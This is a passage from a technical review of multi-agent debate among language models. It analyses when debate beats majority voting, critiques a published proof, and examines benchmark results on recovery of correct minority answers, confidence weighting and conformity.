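Yet the group results were close to what that model predicts. On questions with a fixed set of options, three rounds of debate beat the vote over the initial answers by 1.2 percentage points with both Qwen and Gemma. The gain with Llama-3.1-8B was 0.5 points, which was inconclusive. Debate made four times as many calls as the vote. With Qwen and Gemma, it gave no clear gain over agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. It did beat those agents with Llama, mainly because reconsidering alone had made Llama worse.

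Debate also increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with agents reconsidering alone. Batra and colleagues express this loss of independence as a number of effective voters, 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. The number falls from three when the agents are independent to one when they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents working alone.

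An agent can therefore respond to reasons without being good at telling which ones are sound. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates the effect of seeing peers' reasons from that of seeing their answers in a panel of five GPT-4o agents. On questions where the agents disagreed, 42.2% of individual answers were right after the agents reconsidered alone, 44.5% after they saw their peers' answers, and 45.9% after they saw the reasoning too. The martingale model rules out such an improvement in individual accuracy. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents saw their peers' answers and reasoning or reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, exchanging reasons made the group's answer right on 107 questions and wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

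An agent's ability to judge arguments may depend on its underlying model. Wu and colleagues found that majority pressure kept agents from correcting themselves on logic puzzles, but stronger models were better at both giving sound arguments and following them. If so, the counting model should describe weak agents better than strong ones. The experiments with GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-32B show no sign of this, but the majority vote already scored above 85% on most of those benchmarks, which left little room for improvement.

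### Weighting answers by confidence

Changing the update rule alone can break the neutral result. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, each agent reports a confidence from 0 to 10 along with its answer. In the mathematical model, its peers add that confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1, to their tallies instead of a full vote. If right answers come with a rescaled confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones with 0.5, and three of the five answers are right, the agent with the tally (3, 2) ends up with a belief of (3 + 2.7)/(5 + 2.7 + 1.0), or about 0.66. Averaged over every possible split of the five answers, its new belief is about 0.65, up from 0.6.

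The paper's theorem generalises this example. If confidence correlates with correctness, the belief becomes a *submartingale*, a sequence whose expected next value is at least its current one. The proof replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, so it strictly needs somewhat more than a positive correlation, but the idea is sound. Conversely, agents that are more confident when wrong will make the panel less accurate, and language models often overstate their confidence. In an earlier experiment, Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, had GPT-4o-mini debate a Phi model on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects. The debate scored 83.5% with confidence figures calibrated to match actual accuracy, and 80.1% with uncalibrated ones.

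*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* uses reinforcement learning to teach the agents to report calibrated confidence and to use the confidence their peers report. The program also samples ten answers and starts the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. Coverage rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

If debate only counted answers, starting with more varied ones could easily make it less likely to succeed. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, all three wrong answers enter the debate, and the share of right ones falls from 70% to 40%. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of different answers grows. That is plausible only if the agents can recognise a right answer.

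The table shows accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions that was not part of the training.

| Method | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: GPQA | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: MMLU | Llama: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.8 | 76.4 | 33.5 | 87.0 | 71.1 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary debate | 84.7 | 72.7 | 33.9 | 85.0 | 68.0 | 31.6 |
| Debate with confidence | 91.0 | 76.9 | 35.0 | 88.2 | 72.0 | 35.2 |
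| Confidence and varied start | 93.2 | 76.9 | 36.1 | 89.0 | 71.3 | 35.2 |

Ordinary debate again lost to the vote on GSM8K and MMLU, while the modified debates beat the vote on all three tests. Most of the gains are small, and the largest is on GPQA. It is also hard to attribute them to debate, because the debating agents had extra training that the voting agents lacked, and five agents debating for five rounds make far more calls than five agents voting. A vote among the trained agents, weighted by confidence, would have been a better comparison. The training suggests that such a vote might have done well, since the agents learned to skip the discussion and write only a final answer. The experimenters had to reward phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think" to keep them engaging with one another.

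Other proposals try to give right answers an advantage. *Breaking the Martingale Curse* attributes the neutral result to errors that agents share, and has agents predict their peers' answers to make belief in the right answer drift upward. However, under the theorem, debate has no expected gain even when the initial answers are independent, though shared errors certainly make the results worse. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term to the tally for the agent's own critique of what it has read, and shows that belief in the right answer rises if training makes that critique favour the truth.

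Under a rival theorem, debate can beat the vote, assuming at least one initial answer points clearly to the truth. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, consider the two results compatible because the rival theorem describes agents that respond more strongly to a correct answer, while the other describes agents that treat all answers alike.

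## A proof that debating judges can beat the vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) present the rival theorem in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. They set out to prove that a panel of judges is right more often after a debate than in a majority vote over its first verdicts, and they tested the claim on six benchmarks. The proof has serious gaps, but its model of debate includes the fact that an agent can find one argument more convincing than another, which a tally of answers leaves out.

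The debate is a round-robin among seven copies of one model. Each copy gives a verdict, for example on which of two chatbot replies is better, and its reasons. In later rounds, the prompt tells it to consider the others' verdicts but make its own assessment. The debate ends when all seven agree. If they still disagree after ten such rounds, a majority vote decides.

### Responses as evidence

In the model, every question has a *latent concept* behind it, an idea or interpretation that gives rise to both the question and its right answer. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) developed the debate version that Hu and colleagues use. One of their examples asks whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, and the latent concept is the scene with the letter. For a judge, a concept might be a view of what the user wants. One test item asks what a bomb is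 and tells the chatbot to avoid safety issues. A judge who thinks caution matters most may prefer a short, plain reply, while a judge who thinks the user wants information may prefer a fuller one.

An agent doesn't know the true concept, so it divides its belief among several and updates by Bayes' rule. After reading the question x and the responses z₁ to zₙ, its belief in a concept θ is

P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ),

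where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the agent's prior belief in the concept. The others are the probabilities of the question and of each response if that concept lay behind them. The agent then answers according to its updated beliefs.

With only two concepts, the truth and an error, the rule is easier to apply using odds. Suppose an agent is undecided after reading the question, so its odds are even. It then reads three responses, one of which is eight times as probable under the truth as under the error, while each of the other two is twice as probable under the error. The new odds are 8 × ½ × ½ = 2 to 1 for the truth, although a vote would have favored the error 2 to 1. If agents always answer correctly under the true concept and wrongly under the error, each is now right with probability 2/3, and a new majority vote among three of them is right 74% of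 the time.

If the good response favours the truth by only 2 to 1, the odds become 2 × ½ × ½ = ½, or 2 to 1 for the error, and the new vote is right only 26% of the time. A lone correct response therefore beats a wrong majority only if its argument outweighs all the opposing ones combined. In a panel of seven, if the six wrong responses each favoured the error by 2 to 1, the correct one would have to favour the truth by more than 64 to 1. Three correct responses facing four of the same wrong ones would need only about 2.5 to 1 each.

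Zhao and colleagues prove a similar condition for a model that adds up support instead of multiplying odds. A correct minority overtakes the leading wrong answer exactly when its advantage in evidence exceeds its disadvantage in votes and prior belief.

### What the theorem assumes

Five assumptions carry most of the argument:

- The true concept leads to the right answer more often than any other concept does.
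- The question is more probable under the true concept than under any other.
- Every agent gives every concept at least some prior belief.
- Once the concept is fixed, the agents' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one initial response reasons correctly, meaning that it is more probable under the true concept than under any other. Yoa and colleagues call such a response a "correct seed".

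Hu and colleagues assume that no false concept ever explains a question better than the true one. This excludes a failure that Estornell and Liu had studied in the same model. Estornell and Liu define a misconception as a false concept that, to the agent, explains more than half of a set of questions better than the true one. They argue that the expected accuracy of a debate falls as more of its agents share a misconception. Under Hu and colleagues' assumptions, an agent can still start out wrong, but only if its prior belief in an error is strong enough to outweigh the evidence in the question.

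Independence is a reasonable approximation for the first responses, which the agents write separately, but much less so for later ones. Hu and colleagues concede that it may fail if agents "copy or reference one another", and the debate encourages this from the second response on. Even the first responses may share an error, because they come from copies of one model. If the two bad responses in the example repeat a single mistake, the repetition adds no evidence, and the odds should be 8 × ½ = 4 to 1 for the truth. An agent that treats them as independent counts the mistake twice and gets only 2 to 1.

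*Multi-LLM Debate* proves that as the number of similar responses grows, the concept they share comes to determine the agent's next response, regardless of the question and the other responses. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) also warns that correlated responses can entrench a shared misconception. Estornell and Liu tested the effect by showing models eleven responses and varying how many gave one randomly selected answer. The more responses gave that answer, the more likely the models were to repeat it.

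The seed assumption requires at least one judge to give reasoning that points to the true concept. This is much stronger than requiring at least one right verdict, which seven judges choosing between two replies by independent coin tosses would produce by luck 127 times out of 128.

### Where the proof falls short

According to Theorem 4.1, agents are more accurate in the next round after reading a set of responses that contains a seed than after reading a set without one. The proof removes the seed from a set and shows that the odds on the truth fall. That is correct, but it establishes only that adding a seed to a given set increases belief in the true concept. It doesn't cover two sets that differ in other ways. In the example with the weaker seed, the three responses leave the odds at 2 to 1 for the error. Three responses that favour neither side would leave the odds even, so the set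 without a seed is better.

This comparison depends only on the seed. The assumption about the question has no effect, because the same question appears on both sides and its factor cancels.

A stronger belief in the true concept does not guarantee better answers when there are more than two concepts. Suppose an agent is choosing among the true concept, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, a near miss, which is right 80% of the time, and a bad mistake, which is right 10% of the time. If its beliefs in them are 20%, 60% and 20%, it answers correctly 68% of the time. It then reads a seed whose probabilities under the three concepts are in the ratio 10 : 1 : 9. Its belief in the true concept rises to 45%, but its belief in the bad mistake rises to 41%, and its accuracy falls to 56%. A stronger belief in the true concept does guarantee better accuracy if there are only two concepts,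 or if all the false ones are equally misleading.

The first step in the proof of Theorem 4.2, the claim that debate beats the vote, is that the agents' average accuracy rises in every round. The proof cites Theorem 4.1 for this, but that theorem compares two sets of responses that agents might read in the same round, not one round with the next. With the weak seed, average accuracy drops from 50% to 33% in one round. The proof also needs a seed in every round, but the assumptions provide one only at the start.

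The proof then has to connect average accuracy with the accuracy of a vote. Hu and colleagues write that the initial vote is right with probability at most Acc(0) + ε₀, where Acc(0) is the agents' average accuracy before debate and ε₀ is the benefit of voting. They treat ε₀ as negligible for large panels or well-calibrated agents, but it can be large. If seven independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time, so ε₀ is 11 percentage points. By the voting theorem of Choi and colleagues, it approaches 40 points as more agents are added. It is small when agents mostly make the same mistakes, or when the gains from voting on some questions cancel the losses on others.

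If the calculation keeps ε₀ and a similar term for the final vote, the proof shows, granting the earlier steps, only that debate cannot lose by more than the sum of the two terms, not that it wins.

If a debate ends in unanimity, the final vote is no more accurate than a single agent. To beat an immediate vote, the discussion must therefore raise the agents' average accuracy by more than ε₀, the gain from voting without discussion.

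### Results on six benchmarks

The experiments used four families of models. The BIG-Bench task used here is to judge whether statements about sport are plausible. In JudgeBench and LLMBar, the judge picks the better of two replies. Each TruthfulQA question has one true answer and two false ones. MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything involve images, so Hu and colleagues used a vision version of Qwen for them. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a vote among seven initial responses, then accuracy after debate.

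| Benchmark | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini-2.0-Flash | Reported ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | 70.80 → 71.10 | 76.60 → 72.20 | 81.80 → 74.00 | 81.50 → 82.30 | 2.4–2.8 |
| JudgeBench | 54.60 → 56.70 | 59.52 → 59.68 | 60.84 → 58.90 | 66.13 → 68.06 | 3.7–3.9 |
| LLMBar | 57.83 → 58.83 | 66.22 → 69.81 | 60.25 → 62.58 | 77.75 → 81.83 | 2.2–2.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.15 → 41.62 | 62.39 → 58.51 | 53.94 → 55.34 | 72.01 → 74.30 | 3.0–3.5 |
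| MLLM-Judge | 61.62 → 62.75 | 60.88 → 60.38 | – | 68.00 → 69.25 | 3.2–3.4 |
| JudgeAnything | 84.96 → 84.96 | 68.42 → 67.67 | – | 83.46 → 85.71 | 3.4–7.9 |

Debate beat the vote in 15 of the 22 comparisons, tied in one and lost in six. Gemini gained on all six benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. Gemma, the smallest model, gained on five, by an average of one point over all six. Qwen and Llama lost more than they gained. The best backbone gained most, but the benefit of debate did not rise steadily with backbone quality. With four models from different families, it is hard to tell whether general ability or something particular to each model explains the pattern.

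Most of the differences are small compared with their uncertainty. The paper labels the ± figures as standard errors, but a standard error on JudgeBench's 620 pairs would be about 1.9 points, so the figures look like 95% margins. If the two methods had used separate samples of questions, only Gemini's gain on LLMBar and the losses of Qwen and Llama on BIG-Bench would exceed the combined margin. Even Gemini's gain is doubtful, because margins as small as those reported for LLMBar would require about 1,200 pairs, and the paper describes 419. But both methods judged the same questions, so a paired test might detect smaller differences.

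Single-call accuracy helps explain debate's largest gain and largest loss. Gemini got 76.68% of LLMBar right in one call. Voting added only about one point, and debate added four more. Llama got 78.67% of BIG-Bench right in one call and 81.80% by voting, but debate scored nearly five points below the single call. The theorem predicts an improvement in Llama's case, so either at least one of its assumptions failed or the proof is wrong.

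Hu and colleagues suggest that debate helps on complex tasks where the initial verdicts vary, while a vote is enough on simpler ones. That fits Gemini's large gain on LLMBar but does not explain why discussion lowered Llama's score by almost eight points on questions about sport.

On JudgeBench, the number of correct agents at first varied widely from question to question. After two rounds of discussion, the seven agents were either all right or all wrong on most questions. Hu and colleagues tried to preserve some variety by passing on only five responses, chosen to include as many different answers as possible, but accuracy did not consistently improve. They suspect that judging tasks have too few possible answers for the method to help.

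### The cost of the debates

Seven agents that answer once and then debate for ten rounds make 77 calls, compared with seven for the vote. Many debates end sooner because the agents agree, but debate still uses far more compute. Agents also use compute to read one another's answers. A full ten-round debate uses as much compute as nearly 200 independent samples, based on Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula and the paper's token counts for Gemma on LLMBar. There was no vote with a comparable compute budget, so some of the gain could in principle come from the additional compute.

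Much shorter debates did almost as well. After three rounds, or at most 28 calls, Gemini had reached 81.30% on LLMBar and 67.60% on JudgeBench. Hu and colleagues also propose a rule that stops the debates once the distribution of correct verdicts barely changes for two rounds in a row. It stopped them after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most about one point compared with all ten. Because counting correct verdicts requires an answer key, the rule could help someone choose the number of rounds on a labelled sample, but it can't be used to decide when to stop a debate over a new question.

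It was usually better to spend the budget on a better model than on a debate. On five of the six benchmarks, a single Gemini call was more accurate than a debate among copies of any of the smaller models. The exception was JudgeAnything, where a debate among copies of Gemma scored 84.96% and a single Gemini call scored 81.63%.

A judged debate did worse than the round-robin format. With Gemini in every role, a format in which debaters argued opposite sides before a judge scored 60.65% on JudgeBench and 73.92% on LLMBar, both about three points below a single call. Hu and colleagues suspect that giving the wrong side an equal chance to persuade the judge hurts performance when the task is to weigh fine differences.

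### Why the two theorems disagree

The two theorems make different assumptions about how agents read one another. In Choi and colleagues' model, an agent only tallies its peers' answers, so a careful proof counts no more than a guess. In the latent-concept model, an agent reads the whole response, and one convincing response can change the odds as much as several weak ones, so a minority can win.

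But reading the reasons does not by itself create an expected gain. Suppose an agent gives the truth a probability of 60% and reads one response from a copy of itself. A good response has a probability of 80% under the truth and 20% under the error, and a bad response has probabilities of 20% and 80%. The copy has the same beliefs, so it writes a good response 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time. A good response raises the reader's belief in the truth to 86%, and a bad one lowers it to 27%. The average is 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27, which is 60% again, so the belief is a martingale here too.

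Theorem 4.1 gives a more favourable result because it considers only the cases in which a good response has appeared, which here are the 56% in which belief rises. The seed assumption excludes the falls in belief that would otherwise cancel these rises.

With several responses, the average belief does move, but not necessarily towards the truth. If the agent reads two responses from separate copies and treats them as evidence about one shared concept, its average belief in the truth rises from 60% to 61.3%, but falls from 40% to 38.7% if every copy starts at 40%. Like a vote, the exchange strengthens whichever concept the copies already favour.

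Nobody can directly observe whether a debate contains a seed, so Yoa and colleagues' system relies on an agent's confidence instead. One agent answers alone and consults others only if the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest it is unsure. To prove that this helps, they assume that seeing a seed raises accuracy by at least some fixed amount, and that consulting others does no harm on average when no seed appears. The first assumption fails in the weak-seed example, where the wrong responses outweigh the good one.

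For debate to help on average, agents must be better at recognising sound reasoning than at producing it. In the calculation with the copy, the agent wrote and read with the same beliefs, so it had no such advantage. Zhao and colleagues show that, in their additive model, evidence from checking the arguments raises an agent's belief in the right answer only if the share of that evidence supporting the answer exceeds the agent's current belief in it. An agent that is 60% confident in the right answer would become less confident if only 55% of the new evidence supported it. *Learning from Self-Debate* sets essentially the same condition for an agent's private critique of what it has read.

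Better reasoning also has to persuade the other agents. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, agents corrected themselves less often when the good arguments came from GPT-5-mini than when they came from the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. For puzzles of size eight, the rates were 80% and 93%, respectively.

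## Correct answers that a majority vote misses

If debate can do something that voting cannot, it should do better on questions that one agent gets right while most of the others make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues measured how common such questions are, how many of them debate answers correctly, and how many correct majority answers debate replaces with wrong ones.

### A formula for the gain over a vote

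Coverage is the accuracy of the initial vote plus the *recoverable headroom*, H, the share of questions that the vote misses although some agent is right. On the remaining questions, no agent is right at first. Three rates describe what debate then does:

- The *recovery rate*, R, is the share of headroom questions that the debate gets right.
- The *new-correctness rate*, I, is the share of questions with no correct initial answer that the debate gets right.
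- The *damage rate*, L, is the share of questions the vote had right that the debate gets wrong.

The debate's gain over the vote is the share of questions it corrects minus the share it spoils. A corrected question either had a right answer among the proposals, which contributes H·R, or had none, which contributes the share of such questions times I. A spoiled question is one that the vote had right. So

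gain = H·R + Pr(no correct proposal)·I − Pr(vote correct)·L.

For example, a panel's vote might be right on 70% of questions, with headroom of 12% and no correct proposal on the other 18%. If R is 50%, I is 5% and L is 4%, the gain is 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.05 − 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.060 + 0.009 − 0.028, or 4.1 percentage points. The debate would then score 74.1%, well below the coverage of 82%.

The formula is an accounting identity, so it would hold even if a coin decided the final answers, but it shows how sensitive debate is to damage. In the example, one more point of damage lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, while one more point of recovery raises it by only 0.12. A debate that overturned a tenth of the correct majority votes would lose 7 points, cancelling everything it gained elsewhere. The formula also compares debate with a vote over the same few initial answers, which uses far less compute,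 so a positive gain doesn't show that debate beats voting at equal compute.

With four agents running on Qwen3-4B, headroom averaged between 7 and 8 points over five benchmarks. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) found slightly more, about 10 points, with three agents. They split two to one on 39.1% of questions, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used ten agents on harder questions and found gaps of up to 32.3 points between coverage and majority-vote accuracy.

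Correct minority answers are hard to recover because a lone dissenting agent is usually wrong. In *Minority Sentinel*, using a language model as the judge lowered accuracy by 1.37 points, while a small classifier trained on features of the debate logs raised it by 1.71 points. The classifier overturned only 48 majority answers, 39 of them correctly, so it missed most of the possible 10-point gain.

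### Agents made by altering the weights

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits coverage. Zhao and colleagues tried to vary the agents with a technique from Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set in training. The technique adds a small random number to every weight:

new weights = old weights + σ × noise,

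where the noise comes from a standard normal distribution and σ sets its size. Zhao and colleagues used values of σ from 0.0005 to 0.002. Every draw gives a slightly different model without any training.

Gan and Isola found that many random changes to a model's weights improve it at a given task, although one would expect them to do nothing or do harm. They also found that this happens more often in larger models, and that a change that helps with one task tends to hurt others. They concluded that a "thicket" of specialists surrounds the original weights. Their method tests up to several thousand variants on a small set of labelled problems, keeps the best (50, for example) and takes a majority vote among them.

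The four most accurate variants may be a poor choice for a four-agent debate if they all solve the same questions. Suppose variants A and B both solve questions 1 to 8 out of ten, while variant C solves only questions 5 to 10. A and B are each more accurate than C, but together they cover eight questions, while A and C cover all ten. Zhao and colleagues therefore build the panel one agent at a time, always adding the variant that most increases coverage on a set of practice questions. They drew the agents from 500 variants of Qwen3-4B and 300 of OLMo-3-7B.

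That procedure needs an answer key. A second version measures agreement instead of correctness, crediting each agent's answer with the share of the whole pool that gave the same answer. The panel's score on a question is the highest credit any of its agents earns. This is an odd way to look for correct minorities, because if 60% of the pool answers B and 30% answers C, adding an agent that answers C to a panel that already has one answering B doesn't raise the score, even if C is right.

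Neither version raised coverage much. On five benchmarks with Qwen, four ordinary copies covered 83.0% of questions, four agents chosen for correctness covered 84.9%, and four chosen by agreement covered 83.9%. Nearly all of the increase from choosing for correctness came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, where coverage rose from 76.3% to 84.7%. Choosing from 500 variants gave no more coverage than choosing from 50.

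Altering the weights probably doesn't release hidden expertise either. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and gave each agent its own token preferences by adding a fixed random number to each token's score. On a set of competition mathematics problems, OLMo-3-7B scored 63.3% in a single run. A vote among 50 selected weight variants scored 80.7%, and a vote among 50 agents with random token preferences scored 81.3%. An ordinary majority vote over samples from the unaltered model achieved most of that gain, scoring 77.7%. Selection mattered more for weaker models, where it removed unreliable agents. Altering the weights therefore looks mostly like another way to draw varied samples from the same model. A panel of such variants can be treated much like a panel of copies, except that choosing them with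 an answer key adds information the original model did not have.

### Debate against a vote over 20 samples

The main comparison is between a four-agent debate and a majority vote over 20 samples. The debate's result is the agents' vote after three rounds of revision, by which point they have made 16 calls. The 20-sample vote therefore used slightly more calls, although the debaters also used tokens to read shortened versions of one another's answers.

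Zhao and colleagues average the accuracy on eight sets of questions, giving each set equal weight. AMC12, a multiple-choice mathematics contest, has 739 questions, while five MMLU-Redux subjects have 60 each, so a question in one of those subjects counts about 12 times as much as a contest question. The table also gives the accuracy over all 1,685 questions counted equally, calculated from the same results.

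| Method | Qwen: average of 8 sets | Qwen: all questions | OLMo: average of 8 sets | OLMo: all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 20 samples | 71.58 | 78.6 | 58.24 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary debate | 74.79 | 80.6 | 60.12 | 70.7 |
| Debate, agents chosen by agreement | 76.22 | 80.8 | 61.53 | 69.7 |
| Debate, agents chosen for correctness | 77.03 | 81.1 | 62.64 | 70.4 |

In the published averages, ordinary debate beats majority vote by 3.2 points with Qwen and 1.9 with OLMo. When every question counts equally, the leads shrink to 2.0 and 0.5 points. The OLMo lead then amounts to eight questions, and the specially chosen OLMo panels fall behind ordinary debate.

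Much of debate's published lead over the vote with Qwen comes from one subject. On the 60 moral questions, the vote scored 30% and debate scored 50%, a difference of 12 questions that accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points in the overall lead. The debate score is also unstable, since ordinary debate averaged 67.7% on the moral questions when Zhao and colleagues reran it five times with the same sampling settings. They did not rerun the 20-sample vote, so nobody knows whether its 30% was equally unrepresentative.

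The rerun is better evidence that choosing the agents helps. When all panels sampled the same way, panels of agents chosen by agreement beat ordinary debate by about one point on each backbone, and panels of agents chosen for correctness beat it by 1.5 points with Qwen and 2.0 with OLMo. These figures are still averages over the eight unequal sets.

### Whether the exchange or the final judge helps

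These debates use a judge only when the final vote is tied. The judge reads the candidate responses and picks the best-supported answer. Some of the gain might therefore come from breaking ties well, which needs no debate. To check, Zhao and colleagues applied the same vote and tie-break to the answers saved at each stage of the Qwen debates.

| Answers taken from | Plain vote | Vote with tie-break | Coverage | Unanimous |
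|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 76.09 | 76.45 | 83.99 | 66.49 |
| Round 1 | 78.09 | 77.99 | 85.32 | 72.13 |
| Round 2 | 78.32 | 78.34 | 82.20 | 86.14 |
| Round 3 | 78.35 | 78.52 | 80.56 | 91.71 |
| Round 5 | 78.20 | 78.22 | 79.26 | 95.81 |

(The figures are percentages, averaged over four kinds of panel and five benchmarks.)

Applying the judge to the initial answers raises accuracy by only 0.36 points, to 76.45%. Applying it after three rounds of debate gives 78.52%. Debate therefore adds about two points that tie-breaking does not explain, three quarters of them in the first round.

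However, tie-breaking is a weak baseline. Only 8.8% of the initial votes were tied, so most of the disagreements never reached the judge. A judge that reviewed all of them might have recovered more correct answers, or it might have lost accuracy like the one in *Minority Sentinel*.

The experiment also lacks a panel whose agents revise their answers alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna included such a condition, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Agents that reconsidered alone did at least as well as the debaters, and the debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. So the extra rounds account for the two points, but it is uncertain how much the arguments contributed.

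Those models may have been too weak to benefit from debate. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B barely improved on its initial vote, while the newer Qwen3-4B improved steadily. The instructions mattered much less than the model. Agents told to verify their answers against their peers' averaged 78.17%, and agents told only to compare and revise averaged 78.10%.

### Changing the evidence but not the proposals

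Choi and colleagues' martingale result rules out an expected gain from debate if agents only count answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested whether agents respond to the content of the messages they read. They drew 50 GPQA questions and 50 MMLU-Redux questions from each underlying model's saved debates, choosing questions where the initial proposals included both a right and a wrong answer. They kept the question, the agent, its first response and the set of proposals fixed, and varied only the peer messages the agent read.

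In the simplest version, the agent read either three short messages supporting the correct answer or neutral text, then gave a new answer. Average accuracy was 0.325 with neutral text and 0.655 with the supporting messages. Results differed greatly between the two backbones.

| Backbone and questions | Neutral text | Three messages for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA | 0.32 | 0.46 |
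| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Redux | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GPQA | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MMLU-Redux | 0.30 | 0.88 |

OLMo supplied most of the increase but gained less from actual debate. This makes sense if its agents mostly follow their peers. An agent that always deferred to the majority would score very well here, where three agents all endorse the correct answer. It would do just as badly after three messages supporting a wrong answer, but the experiment did not measure the answers agents gave in that case. The test therefore shows that peers' support changes answers, but not that agents can tell when that support is deserved.

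In a more demanding version, the experimenters took one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning from the saved debates, deleted every stated answer and option letter, and matched the two for length. They then measured the odds the model gave to the right answer after reading each. The odds were higher after the correct reasoning for both backbones and both question sets, typically by a factor of 7 to 8 for OLMo and around 100 or more for Qwen.

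Even with the answer letter removed, an agent might just be adopting whatever answer the text supports, since a sound argument still points to the right one. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared how much correct reasoning helped with how much incorrect reasoning hurt, and report that the help was larger in all four combinations. That would be the kind of asymmetry debate needs. But their averages imply that in three of the four, incorrect reasoning left the odds on the right answer slightly higher than the neutral text did. Either any discussion of the problem helps a little, or the neutral text was a poor baseline, and both would exaggerate the asymmetry.

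Real arguments had more influence than bare endorsements. On GPQA, for agents that started out wrong, one correct response from the original debate shifted the odds about as much as two short messages of support. On MMLU-Redux, it shifted them more than three such messages did. A single correct agent with a good explanation could therefore outweigh two peers who only state a wrong answer, though in a debate those peers give explanations too.

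### How debate loses correct answers

Debate could in principle exceed the coverage of the initial answers, but in practice it fell well short of that coverage. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues chose the panels using contest mathematics problems and tested them on 300 MMLU-Redux questions. The figures in the table are numbers of questions.

| Panel | Initial vote right | Covered at first | Recovered | Newly correct | Spoiled | Final right |
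|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chosen by agreement | 217 | 252 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 229 |
| Qwen, chosen for correctness | 226 | 251 | 12 | 1 | 9 | 230 |
| OLMo, chosen by agreement | 166 | 210 | 16 | 2 | 9 | 175 |
| OLMo, chosen for correctness | 162 | 208 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 169 |

The first Qwen panel started with at least one correct answer on 84.00% of the questions and finished with an accuracy of 76.33%. It recovered 16 of the 35 headroom questions. By the fifth round, the share of questions with at least one correct answer had also fallen to 76.33%, so even a perfect judge could not have done better by choosing among the remaining answers.

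Coverage falls when the last agent holding a right answer gives it up. In the wider set of Qwen debates, coverage rose from 84.0% to 85.3% in the first round, as agents found some new right answers, then dropped to 79.3% by the fifth. Accuracy hardly changed after the first round, while agreement kept growing. Of the 7.9 points of headroom at the start, a net 2.1 became correct votes, 4.7 were lost and 1.1 went unused. Stopping after a round or two would make sense, as would keeping the early answers for a separate checker.

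Agents' tendency to side with the majority is a large part of why debate misses correct answers. Batra and colleagues looked at three-agent debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity. In 73% to 83% of them, depending on the model, the agents settled on the initial majority's answer. This tendency helps when the majority is right, but it also removes the correct minority answers that debate is supposed to rescue.

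The two backbones suggest that a better model covers more questions and also recovers a larger share of its headroom. Qwen3-4B is smaller than OLMo-3-7B but stronger on these questions. Its panels covered about 84% of them, against 70% for OLMo's. They had less headroom but recovered nearly half of it, while OLMo's recovered 26% and 36%. On the MATH500 problems, every OLMo panel had between 3.3 and 6.3 points of headroom but still finished below its own initial vote, because the debates lost more correct answers than they recovered. With only two backbones, from different families, the comparison is suggestive at most.

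### Answers that nobody proposed at first

The new-correctness rate is the share of questions that debate ends up answering correctly, among those that every agent initially got wrong. Du and colleagues did not report it. Across five benchmarks with Qwen, the rate was 7.2% to 9.9%, depending on the panel. In the MMLU-Redux runs in the table above, it was about 2% (6 of 279 questions).

These successes add little to overall accuracy, because most questions have a right answer among the proposals. They contributed between 0.33 and 0.67 points in the MMLU-Redux runs. On the five benchmarks they were worth roughly one to two points, compared with three to four from recovered answers. (The second estimate is approximate, since it multiplies rates averaged over benchmarks, and the product of averages need not equal the average of the products.)

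Whether debate brings out reasoning that a model "cannot otherwise express" depends on which of the three readings is meant. If the phrase means correct answers that the model produced but the vote rejected, debate does bring them out. The panels recovered 41% to 53% of their headroom on the five benchmarks. However, the model had already expressed these answers, and the new-correctness rate is not relevant to this reading.

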